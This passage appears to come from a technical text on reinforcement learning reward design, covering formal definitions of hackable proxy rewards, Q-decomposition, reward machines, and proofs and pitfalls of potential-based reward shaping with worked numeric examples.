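### Leaving a term out

No designer can measure everything, so every practical reward omits something. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an incomplete reward, or proxy, is safe to optimise. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Writing J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under the two rewards, this means policies π and π′ with

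J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, so changing a policy to score higher on the proxy never lowers its score on the true reward. Two policies may still score equally on one reward and differently on the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy omits the kitchen and gives 1 for each of the other rooms, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. If it rewards only the attic, it does, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy can also ignore some differences in value. When the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each still reverses no rankings. When the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5. Roughly, a designer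 can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any one that stays in, which rules out omitting crashes from any sensible driving reward.

The safe cases depend on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Suppose it can also decide by tossing a coin, and the proxy again omits only the kitchen. Cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen for certain earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so a proxy that was safe for the eight fixed choices of rooms is hackable once the robot can randomise.

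The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if all of them have the same expected return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies identically. In any finite environment, if the set of policies contains an open set and a pair of non-trivial rewards is unhackable, the two rewards must be equivalent. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy that a sufficiently small change to its action probabilities can produce.

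A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits that pair, with later visits discounted. In the space of these discounted visit counts, each non-trivial reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Let r₁ and r₂ be unit vectors in those directions for two rewards. If they differ, a small step along r₁ − r₂ raises the first return and lowers the second. An open set of policies has room for such a step, so the rewards are hackable. If r₁ and r₂ are the same, the rewards rank all policies identically and are not hackable.

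Restricting attention to good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies whose proxy return is within a small distance of the best contains an open set. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies. With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, the result reverses, and every reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line. Returns along a line can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a second non-trivial reward must rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order.

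For shaping, the theorem implies that training on R + F either keeps the ranking of all policies or reverses some pair. A reversed pair need not affect the optimal policy. On Klassen's road, a bonus of 3 per forward move did not change the optimal policy at γ = 0.9. With the bonus, a rider who starts at position 1, moves up and then shuttles between positions 2 and 3 forever gets 7.2, while one who shuttles between 1 and 2 gets 5.8. If the second rider has a tiny chance of continuing to the goal, its task return is slightly higher than the first rider's, but its shaped return is still clearly lower. Policy invariance protects only the top of the ranking, so a learner that stops early may end up with a policy from further down.

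Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversed pair even if no learner would come across it, and it treats all reversals alike, however small the loss. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which compares the learner with a base policy such as typical human driving. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy is hackable if optimising it gives a lower true return than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable. The looser test is closer to what a designer needs to know, but its result depends on the choice of base policy, and a proxy passes more easily when that policy is poor.

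### Learning each term separately

When the reward is a weighted sum, the designer can also split the learning by term. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each reward term its own learner, which estimates Q-values for that term alone. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. Each learner may then need only part of the state, so a learner for fuel, for example, can ignore pedestrians.

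For any fixed policy this is exact, since the expected return of a sum is the sum of the expected returns. It may not be exact when each learner uses Q-learning, because the update values each action as if the agent will, from the next step on, do whatever is best for that learner's own term, and the arbitrator may choose other actions.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues show the error with a small example in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017). An agent can take prize 1, take prize 2 or wait, and taking either prize ends the episode. Suppose each prize is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The learner for prize 1 values taking prize 1 at 1, taking prize 2 at 0 and waiting at 0.9. The value for waiting assumes that the agent will take prize 1 one step later. The learner for prize 2 assigns the same values with the prizes swapped.

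| Action | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Sum | True optimal value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take prize 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take prize 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The arbitrator waits, and because the values are the same at every step, it keeps waiting and never collects a prize. The agent could get the sum of 1.8 only by taking both prizes on the next step, which is impossible. The sum of the maxima is larger than the maximum of the sum. Random tie-breaking doesn't help, because waiting isn't tied with any other action.

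Now suppose both learners evaluate the policy that the arbitrator actually follows. If that policy is to wait forever, waiting is worth 0 to both learners, while their values for taking prize 1 sum to 1, so the arbitrator switches to prize 1. Waiting once and then taking prize 1 is then worth 0.9 to learner 1 and 0 to learner 2. This sum of 0.9 is less than 1, so the arbitrator keeps taking the prize immediately.

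Sarsa evaluates the shared policy in this way because it updates with the action the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars found that local Sarsa learners lead to a globally optimal policy, while local Q-learners lead to a suboptimal one. Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that evaluate the arbitrator's current best action, since the summed values then satisfy the same equation as the optimal Q-values of the whole task. Their proof requires every learner to see the full state, which removes much of the efficiency that made the split attractive.

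They tested learners without access to the full state in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 fruits, two ghosts and about 10²⁸ states. Each fruit had its own learner, which saw only the player's position and whether its fruit was still there. With separate maximisation and γ = 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 fixed this and gave near-optimal play, because distant fruits no longer counted for much. Shared evaluation at γ = 0.9 was also near-optimal. It handled noisy rewards much better, and still did better when the noise had 100 times the variance. Shared evaluation therefore worked outside the conditions of its proof, at least in this game, while the low discount factor worked only when the rewards had no noise.

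### Splitting a task into stages

Some tasks don't divide into terms that apply at every moment. A robot that has to bring coffee to an office should get a reward of 1 for entering the office with coffee and 0 for entering without it. If the state records only the robot's position, a Markov reward must be the same for both visits.

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe such tasks with a small diagram of stages. A reward machine has a finite set of stages, a starting stage, rules for moving between stages when certain events occur, and a reward function for each stage. In their coffee task, the robot starts in stage 0 and moves to stage 1 when it picks up coffee. Reaching the office in stage 1 ends the task with a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration at any point ends it with no reward. The reward depends on doing two things and avoiding a third, which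 a weighted sum of separate terms handles badly.

The learner's state becomes the pair (position, stage), so a grid of 100 cells with two stages has 200 states. The reward is Markov again because the stage contains everything about the past that affects the reward. Any algorithm that finds an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP also finds one here. Recording the agent's last action fixed the two-state task in the previous section in the same way.

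A reward machine with one stage can express any Markov reward. With more stages, it can express sequences, alternatives, loops, prohibitions and any other distinction between histories that a finite list of regular expressions can make. It cannot count without limit, because a reward that depends on exactly how many times the robot has visited a room, however large the number, would need infinitely many stages.

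The learner can use the stages because the designer has written them down. Suppose the robot wanders into the office without coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that this step earns nothing in stage 0, but the machine's rules also give the reward and next stage that the same step would have produced in stage 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore update the Q-values for every stage after every step, so the robot learns the way to the office before it has ever found coffee. Tabular Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions, because movement in the grid does not depend on the stage, so each imagined step has the same probability as a real one.

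They also tried a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each move between stages and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learns quickly, but it can settle on a worse route. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps away and 10 steps from the office, and another is 5 steps away and 4 steps from the office. The policy for "get coffee" receives a bonus for reaching stage 1 and learns to collect it as early as possible, so the agent goes to the nearer machine and takes 13 steps in total instead of 9. Like the separate learners for the two prizes, this policy maximises its own part of the reward without accounting for what the agent does next.

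Another of their methods keeps a single policy and gives each stage a potential to guide the learner through the task without changing which policies are optimal.

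## Potential-based shaping and the proof that it keeps the optimal policy

The stage potentials in that method rely on a theorem from 1999. Ng, Harada and Russell asked which shaping rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its optimal policies, and they found essentially one formula. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

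F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. The number is usually a guess at how promising the state is, such as minus the distance to the goal. The guess doesn't have to be good. The 1999 theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, and later work extended the result to potentials that change. The name comes from physics. A cyclist who rides around a hilly circuit back to the start has climbed exactly as far as she has descended, whichever road she took.

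By the theorem, if F has this form, the shaped task and the original task have the same optimal policies in every environment and for every task reward. For any other F, there is some environment and task reward for which training on R + F leads to a policy that is not optimal for R.

### A loop that gains nothing

A chain of three states, s0, s1 and the goal, shows the difference. From s0 the agent can only move to s1, and from s1 it can move to the goal or back to s0. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent that goes straight from s0 to the goal gets a return of 0.9.

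The designer knows that s1 is nearer the goal and chooses potentials of 0 for s0, 0.5 for s1 and 0 for the goal. Moving from s0 to s1 now earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Leaving s1 in either direction adds −0.5 to the reward, because both neighbours have a potential of 0. The loop from s0 to s1 and back earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it. The direct route earns 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

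A plain bonus of 0.5 for entering s1, with no charge for leaving, looks like much the same hint. With it, the direct route earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. But the agent can also go back and forth and collect the bonus on every second step, which earns 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. This is the circling bicycle reduced to two moves. The optimal Q-values show where the policy changes:

| Move | Task reward only | With the potential | With the plain bonus |
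| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 to s1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.63 |
| s1 to the goal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| s1 back to s0 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 2.37 |

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can have positive shaping rewards, and that the theorem only ensures that looping brings no advantage over other policies. For an agent that starts at s1, the total discounted shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.095 for one lap and −0.5 for endless laps. Going to the goal also gives −0.5, so only the task reward determines whether endless looping or going to the goal is better.

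The size of the potential cannot change which policy is best either. If the designer sets the potential of s1 to 500, the direct route earns 450 + 0.9 × (1 − 500), which is still 0.9. A potential of −500 gives the same total. Potentials this extreme may still make learning much slower.

Without the factor γ, F would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the agent could collect extra reward by going in circles. It would receive the gain from moving to a higher-potential state one step before the loss from moving back, and discounting would make the loss smaller. With a potential of 3 at s1, each lap from s0 would earn 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3. Endless laps would earn about 1.58, compared with 1.2 for the direct route, so the agent would loop. In this chain, the simpler formula still keeps the optimal policy as long as the potential of s1 stays below about 2.1.

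### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Take any run through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_N. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

The term γΦ(x₁) appears in the opening bracket with a plus sign and in the next one with a minus sign. The same happens to γ²Φ(x₂) and to every later term except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

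return with shaping = return without shaping + γ^N Φ(x_N) − Φ(x₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then γ^N Φ(x_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. This leaves −Φ(x₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount.

The Q-values follow directly. Let the agent start in state s, take action a and then follow some policy. Chance may lead it along many different runs, but each of them loses Φ(s), so their average does too. This is true of every policy and therefore also of the best one:

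Q*(shaped) = Q* − Φ(s) and V*(shaped) = V* − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state does not change which action is best. In the table, the two entries for s1 fall from 1.00 and 0.81 to 0.50 and 0.31, so the gap between them stays at 0.19.

Klassen presents the proof in another form, which starts from the Bellman equation. According to this equation, the optimal value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

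Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The terms after R are F and the discounted maximum of Q* − Φ in the next state, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the shaped task's optimal action-value function.

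*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives another proof using discounted visit counts, which Skalse and colleagues also use to describe rewards as directions. Shaping subtracts a state's potential when the agent leaves it and adds γ times that potential when the agent arrives. The discounted count of visits to a state equals its starting probability plus γ times the discounted count of moves into it, so the additions and subtractions cancel except for the start. Total shaping is therefore minus the average potential of the starting states, whatever the agent does. In the chain, an agent that goes straight from s0 to the goal has visit counts of 1 for s0 and 0.9 for s1, so its shaping total is 0.45 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0. An agent that loops forever has counts of about 5.26 and 4.74, and its total is also zero.

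None of these proofs requires known transition probabilities, so the designer can apply the formula to an environment that nobody has modelled, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

### The converse

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a counterexample for any shaping reward that is not potential-based, following the pattern Ng, Harada and Russell used. Its three states are A, B and an end state. From A, the agent can reach the end state directly or through B.

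With a potential that is zero at the end, the direct move earns −Φ(A) in shaping. The detour earns γΦ(B) − Φ(A) and then, one step later, −Φ(B). After discounting, this also comes to −Φ(A). Now take an arbitrary F and measure how much more shaping the detour earns than the direct move:

Δ = F(A, B) + γF(B, end) − F(A, end)

If Δ is zero for every pair of states A and B, then setting Φ(s) = −F(s, end) gives F(A, B) = γΦ(B) − Φ(A), which is the potential-based form. So if F does not have that form, Δ is nonzero for some pair of states.

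For that pair, the direct move gets a task reward of Δ/2 and every other move gets 0. If Δ is positive, the direct move is better than the detour by Δ/2. Shaping raises the detour's return by Δ relative to the direct move's, which makes the detour better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the detour is better for the task but the direct move is better with shaping, so the learner takes the wrong route in both cases.

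A bonus of 0.5 for entering B gives Δ = 0.5, so the direct move gets a task reward of 0.25. The agent prefers the direct move when the detour is worth 0, but the bonus raises the detour's value to 0.5, so the agent takes the detour instead. This environment has no loops, so a bonus can change the optimal policy even without them.

The proof starts with a fixed F and then constructs an environment and a task reward for which F changes the optimal policy. The converse is therefore a claim about all environments, and it does not imply that a particular bonus does harm in a particular one. Ng, Harada and Russell wrote that other changes to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take the converse to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, which is a much stronger claim.

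Harmless exceptions are easy to find once the environment is known. In the chain, a plain bonus for entering s1 does not change the optimal policy if it is below about 0.21. If the agent could not move back from s1, a bonus of any size would be harmless, because every run would collect it exactly once. Grześ gives a general condition for one kind of exception. In a discounted task that never ends, F is safe if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. For instance, if a coin toss decides the next state whatever the agent does, a bonus for one of the two outcomes does not change the optimal policy.

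Such exceptions depend on details that can change. The limit of 0.21 holds for a goal reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and a designer who changes either must recalculate it. In a large environment with unknown transition probabilities, the designer cannot calculate it at all. These difficulties are the practical reason to use the formula, even though the converse does not rule out all other bonuses.

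Like rescaling all rewards, adding a constant c to every reward can be safe. It is a special case of potential-based shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, but only if the task never ends. In the chain, which ends at the goal, adding 0.2 to every reward makes the direct route worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, while looping forever earns 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. The agent now avoids the goal because reaching it ends the rewards. The constant corresponds to a potential of −2 in every state, and the nonzero potential at the goal changes the optimal policy.

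### Where a run ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term γ^N Φ(x_N), which doesn't vanish in a task that ends. If the agent's actions affect where or when the run ends, they also affect this term, and it can change the optimal policy.

In an example from Grześ, one action from the starting state leads to a worthless exit, with a task reward of 0, and another leads to a good exit, with a task reward of 100. The potential is 0 at the starting state, 1000 at the worthless exit and 10 at the good one. With shaping, the worthless exit earns 1000γ and the good exit earns 100 + 10γ, so the worthless exit is the better choice when γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the worthless exit earns 900 and the good exit earns 109.

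This apparent counterexample to the theorem comes from how programs handle the end of an episode. In the theorem's endless version of the task, an agent that entered the worthless exit would stay there and receive (0.9 − 1) × 1000 = −100 on every later step. Discounted to the moment of entry, these rewards add up to −900 and cancel the 900 it received on entering. A program that stops the episode at the exit leaves out these negative rewards.

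The remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward on the last move to zero instead, but then found that this doesn't work. It fails, for example, when each exit has one extra state in front of it, with potential 1000 before the worthless exit and 10 before the good one. With no shaping on the last move, the path to the worthless exit still earns 900, while the path to the good exit earns 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 99. If the exits have zero potential instead, the shaping reward on the last move cancels the shaping reward earned earlier. The path to the worthless exit then earns 900 − 0.9 × 1000 = 0, and the path to the good exit earns 9 + 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 90, the same as their task returns.

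A designer who writes the potential by hand can easily follow this rule. A potential learned from data may not be zero at the terminal states, so, as Bahrpeyma notes, the designer has to impose the condition explicitly.

Many training programs stop a run after a fixed number of steps, which makes whatever state the agent is in at that point terminal. Suppose the chain has a limit of three steps and the potential of s1 is 1.5. An agent that goes from s0 to s1, back to s0 and to s1 again is at s1 when time runs out. Its task return is 0, but it is left with 0.729 × 1.5, or about 1.09, in shaping reward. The direct route earns only 0.9, so the agent prefers to be at s1 when the run stops. Grześ's rule is to use a potential of zero for the state in which a run stops, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in the middle of other runs.

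The leftover term can be useful for a program that plans a few steps ahead. Every plan it considers stops at the planning horizon, and if the potential there is zero, shaping cannot affect which plan looks best. For Sorg and colleagues' bird with three steps of foresight, all plans would still tie. A potential that rose towards the worm and was not set to zero at the horizon would break the tie by standing in for the rewards the bird could not foresee. However, shaping would then no longer be guaranteed to keep the optimal policy. Grześ cites work by Eck and colleagues on this kind of planning, in which policy invariance holds only as the horizon approaches infinity.

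Without discounting, γ^N is 1 however long the run is, so the leftover term is the potential of the final state. This term doesn't change how completed runs from the same start rank if all terminal states have the same potential, because each run then gains the same amount. In Klassen's bicycle road example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. With shaping, a forward move between positions has a reward of −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward move −1 − 3 = −4, while the last move keeps its 100. A trip back and forth still has a total reward of −2. The direct ride from position 1 earns 106 instead of 97, and every other completed ride from there also gains 9.

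With γ = 0.9, the potential of 9 at the goal would no longer be neutral, because it would add more to short rides than to long ones. That would do no harm on this road, since the rider should finish early anyway. A potential of zero at the goal is safe in both cases. Klassen requires it in the undiscounted version of the theorem, and also requires that every policy eventually reach the terminal state, as in Watkins and Dayan's proof.

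The remaining condition, a bounded potential, always holds when the number of states is finite. It can fail on an endless corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let γ be 0.9 and let the potential start at 1 and grow by a factor of 1/0.9 with each position. Each step forward then has a shaping reward of zero, because the growth of the potential offsets the discounting. Standing still at position 0 has a shaping reward of −0.1 per step, which adds up to −1 after discounting. If the task gives a reward of 0.05 per step for standing there and nothing for walking, standing is worth 0.5 and is the better policy. With shaping, standing is worth −0.5 and walking forever is worth 0, so the agent walks forever. If the potential were bounded, the shaping rewards for walking would also add up to −1, and standing would remain the better policy.

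### Policies that are merely good

The identity behind the proof holds for every policy, not only optimal ones. Shaping lowers every policy's return from a given starting state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between policies do not change. If a learner stops at a policy whose shaped return is 0.05 below the best possible, its task return is also 0.05 below the best possible. Klassen concludes that potential-based shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

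Potential-based shaping preserves the order of all policies, which is more than policy invariance requires. The plain bonus on Klassen's road kept the optimal policy but reversed the order of two worse ones, whereas potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the returns of both. In the terms Skalse and colleagues use, R and R + F are equivalent, so neither can be hacked relative to the other. A designer can correctly rank half-trained policies by their shaped returns, provided the runs start from the same state or the same mixture of states. The guarantee does not extend to the learning process. A learner with shaping tries different actions from one without it, and if both stop after the same number of steps, they will usually have reached different policies.

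The identity also applies to policies that choose actions at random. In an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal, but an agent that cannot tell certain states apart may do better by randomising, because a fixed choice would always be wrong in one of them. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, prove that potential-based shaping preserves the optimality of such policies. They also find that it does not interfere with soft Q-learning, a variant that favours policies with some randomness. In one of their tests, a grid world with puddles and indistinguishable states, the agent learned the best random policy faster with the added advice.

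### Potentials for actions

A potential over states can indicate that a state is promising, but not which action to take there. If the designer wants to give advice such as "brake before the bend", a number for each state-action pair fits better. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways of using such numbers, look-ahead and look-back advice.

Look-ahead advice has the form

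F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The sum telescopes as before, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which depends on the agent's first action. The shaped Q-value of an action is therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the order of the actions in a state can change.

In the chain, suppose the designer recommends moving on to the goal by giving that action a potential of 0.5 and the other two actions 0. At s1, moving on then has a Q-value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while moving back keeps its 0.81, so an agent that picks the action with the larger Q-value moves back, against the designer's advice. The agent has to add the potential back whenever it chooses an action or works out which action it will take next. The values are then 1 and 0.81 again, and the agent moves on. At the start of training, when all the learned values are zero, the same rule makes the agent try the recommended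 action first. The advice works mainly through the choice of action, and a designer who adds the reward without changing the choice rule loses the guarantee.

Look-back advice compares the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous s, previous a)/γ

From any moment onwards, these rewards add up to minus the previous potential divided by γ. Nothing the agent does now can change that amount, so the rewards don't affect how the current actions rank, and the agent can choose by its Q-values directly. The end of an episode again needs care, because the deduction for each action arrives one step later. The last action therefore keeps its bonus unless the designer deducts it when the episode stops.

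If the potential is the same for all actions in a state, look-ahead advice reduces to ordinary potential-based shaping. The extra freedom of action potentials therefore has a drawback only in states where the designer gives different actions different potentials.

### Several agents in one environment

When several agents learn together, an agent may have no single best policy, because what is best for it depends on what the others do. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) prove that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged.

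The proof uses the same telescoping sum as before. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, shaping lowers the return of every policy the remaining agent might follow by the same amount, the potential of the starting state. Its best reply to the others therefore doesn't change. This applies to each agent separately, so it doesn't matter how many of them receive shaping.

Lu and colleagues independently reached the same result, with a separate potential for each agent, and also proved the converse. Their counterexample is the detour through B, set in an environment where the other agents' actions have no effect.

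This guarantee covers the set of equilibria, but shaping can still affect which of them the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show this in a small coordination game. One agent moves first, choosing between a safe path, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, both agents then choose one of two actions, and they receive 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Matching and playing safe are both equilibria, but failing to match is not, because the agent that moves first could switch to the safe path.

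Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learners on this game for 100,000 episodes, 100 times for each kind of shaping:

| Shaping | Where the agents settled |
| --- | --- |
| None | Matching in 72% of runs |
| Potential that encourages matching | Matching in all runs |
| Potential that encourages failing to match | The safe path |
| Plain bonuses, the largest for failing to match | Failing to match |

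The misleading potential gave its highest value, 15, to the state in which the agents had failed to match. They still didn't settle there, because shaping had not made it an equilibrium. But the potential did steer them away from the risky path, and they ended up with a reward of 9 instead of 10.

The plain bonuses were 5 for entering the starting state, 10 for entering the risky path and 30 for entering the state of failing to match. Leaving aside the 5 that every path collects, failing to match is worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and matching is worth 10 + 10 = 20, so the agents learned to fail deliberately.

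A single agent that stores its Q-values in a table can recover from a bad potential given enough time, because Q-learning still converges to the same optimal policy, but two agents may never recover. Wiewiora proved that a potential acts like a different set of starting Q-values, so it changes what each agent tries early on, which the other then adapts to. Once both have settled into the safe equilibrium, neither can gain by being the only one to leave it. The agents with the misleading potential reached this worse outcome sooner, settling after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 for those without shaping. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describes the guarantee as allowing the agents to learn a different behaviour, but only one that they could also have learned without shaping.

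Whether shaping preserves the Nash equilibria also depends on how episodes end. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, each episode had three moves, and the last one took the agents out of the state they had reached, which subtracted that state's potential from their reward. Grześ considers the same game with only two moves, so that it stops as soon as the agents have matched, failed to match or reached the end of the safe path. The agents then keep the potential of the state they end in, and if the potential for failing to match is large enough, failing to match becomes a new Nash equilibrium. Lu and colleagues avoid this by requiring every terminal state to have a potential of zero.

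## How a potential changes the speed of learning

Both good and bad potentials preserve the optimal policy, but how long a learner takes to find it depends heavily on the potential. Wiewiora's result about starting values explains why for learners that store their Q-values in a table.

### Two learners with the same updates

Suppose two Q-learners have the same learning rate. The first starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the task reward. The second receives only the task reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

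The proof is by induction. Let Δ(s, a) be the total change in an entry so far. Before the first update, Δ is zero in both tables. Now suppose that Δ is still the same in both, and that the learners move from s to s′ and receive task reward r. The first learner's error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

and the second learner's error is

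r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so we can take it outside the maximum, where it becomes γΦ(s′). The two errors are then identical, so Δ is still the same in both tables after the update. If s′ is terminal, both learners count its future value as zero, and the errors match only if Φ(s′) is zero too.

The chain from the previous section illustrates this. The potential is 0.5 at s1 and 0 elsewhere, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and Q₀ is zero. When the agent moves from s1 to the goal, the shaped learner receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and raises its entry from 0 to 0.25. The unshaped learner receives 1, which is 0.5 more than its starting value of 0.5, and raises its entry to 0.75. Both entries rise by 0.25.

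| Move, in order | Shaped learner: before and after | Unshaped learner starting at Φ: before and after | Change in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 to s1 | 0 → 0.225 | 0 → 0.225 | 0.225 |
| s1 to the goal | 0 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.25 |
| s0 to s1 again | 0.225 → 0.45 | 0.225 → 0.45 | 0.225 |

The learners only have the same experiences if they also choose the same actions. They choose each action with the same probability under any rule that depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Wiewiora lists the greedy rule, ε-greedy (greedy except for a fixed share of random choices) and Boltzmann exploration, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled Q-value. A rule that chose actions in proportion to the Q-values themselves would break the equivalence. After the three updates above, the shaped learner would go from s1 to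 the goal with probability 1, and the other learner would do so with probability 0.6.

The result extends to Sarsa and related methods. Wiewiora therefore advises initializing the table with the potential and skipping the shaping rewards when a task has a finite table. A neural network has no such table, so shaping remains useful there. However, Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for nonlinear function approximation. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly. For these methods, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping acts like a baseline, which is a number subtracted from the returns in each state to reduce noise.

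### Good guesses and bad ones

The equivalence suggests that the ideal potential is Φ = V*. With this potential, the unshaped learner starts with the correct value of every state and only has to find out which action achieves it. For the shaped learner, the expected reward of an action becomes Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the learner can find the optimal policy by looking at the next reward alone. In the chain, both steps of the direct route have a reward of 0, while going back from s1 has a reward of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19.

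Even this potential can fail if the table starts from the wrong values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used it on a 25-by-25 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. When all Q-values started at −1 or at 1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to become stable. The best start was slightly below zero. (The paper prints 0.01 but calls this start pessimistic, which only fits −0.01.)

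The reason is that at the first update of each entry, the whole table still holds the starting value Q_init. The entry therefore rises if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q_init and falls if it is below. If γ is 0.95, as in Müller and Kudenko's later grid experiments, a step near the start that leads away from the goal has a shaped reward of about −0.009.

- With Q_init = −1, the threshold is −0.05. Even the wrong step raises its entry, so a greedy learner repeats it.
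- With Q_init = 1, the threshold is 0.05. The right step has a shaped reward of 0, which lowers its entry, so the learner drops it and tries something else.
- With Q_init = −0.01, the threshold is −0.0005. The right step raises its entry and the wrong one lowers it.

With a neural network, the ideal potential may not help much either. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this in a simulated trading game whose optimal values are known exactly, using those values as the potential for PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Across five matched pairs of runs, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and the payoff rose in three of the five pairs. Five pairs are too few to rule out a real benefit.

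Designers rarely know V*, so they must approximate it. Ng, Harada and Russell tested a grid where 80% of moves succeed and the rest go in a random direction. As Klassen explains, they estimated V* as minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, and also tried half that estimate.

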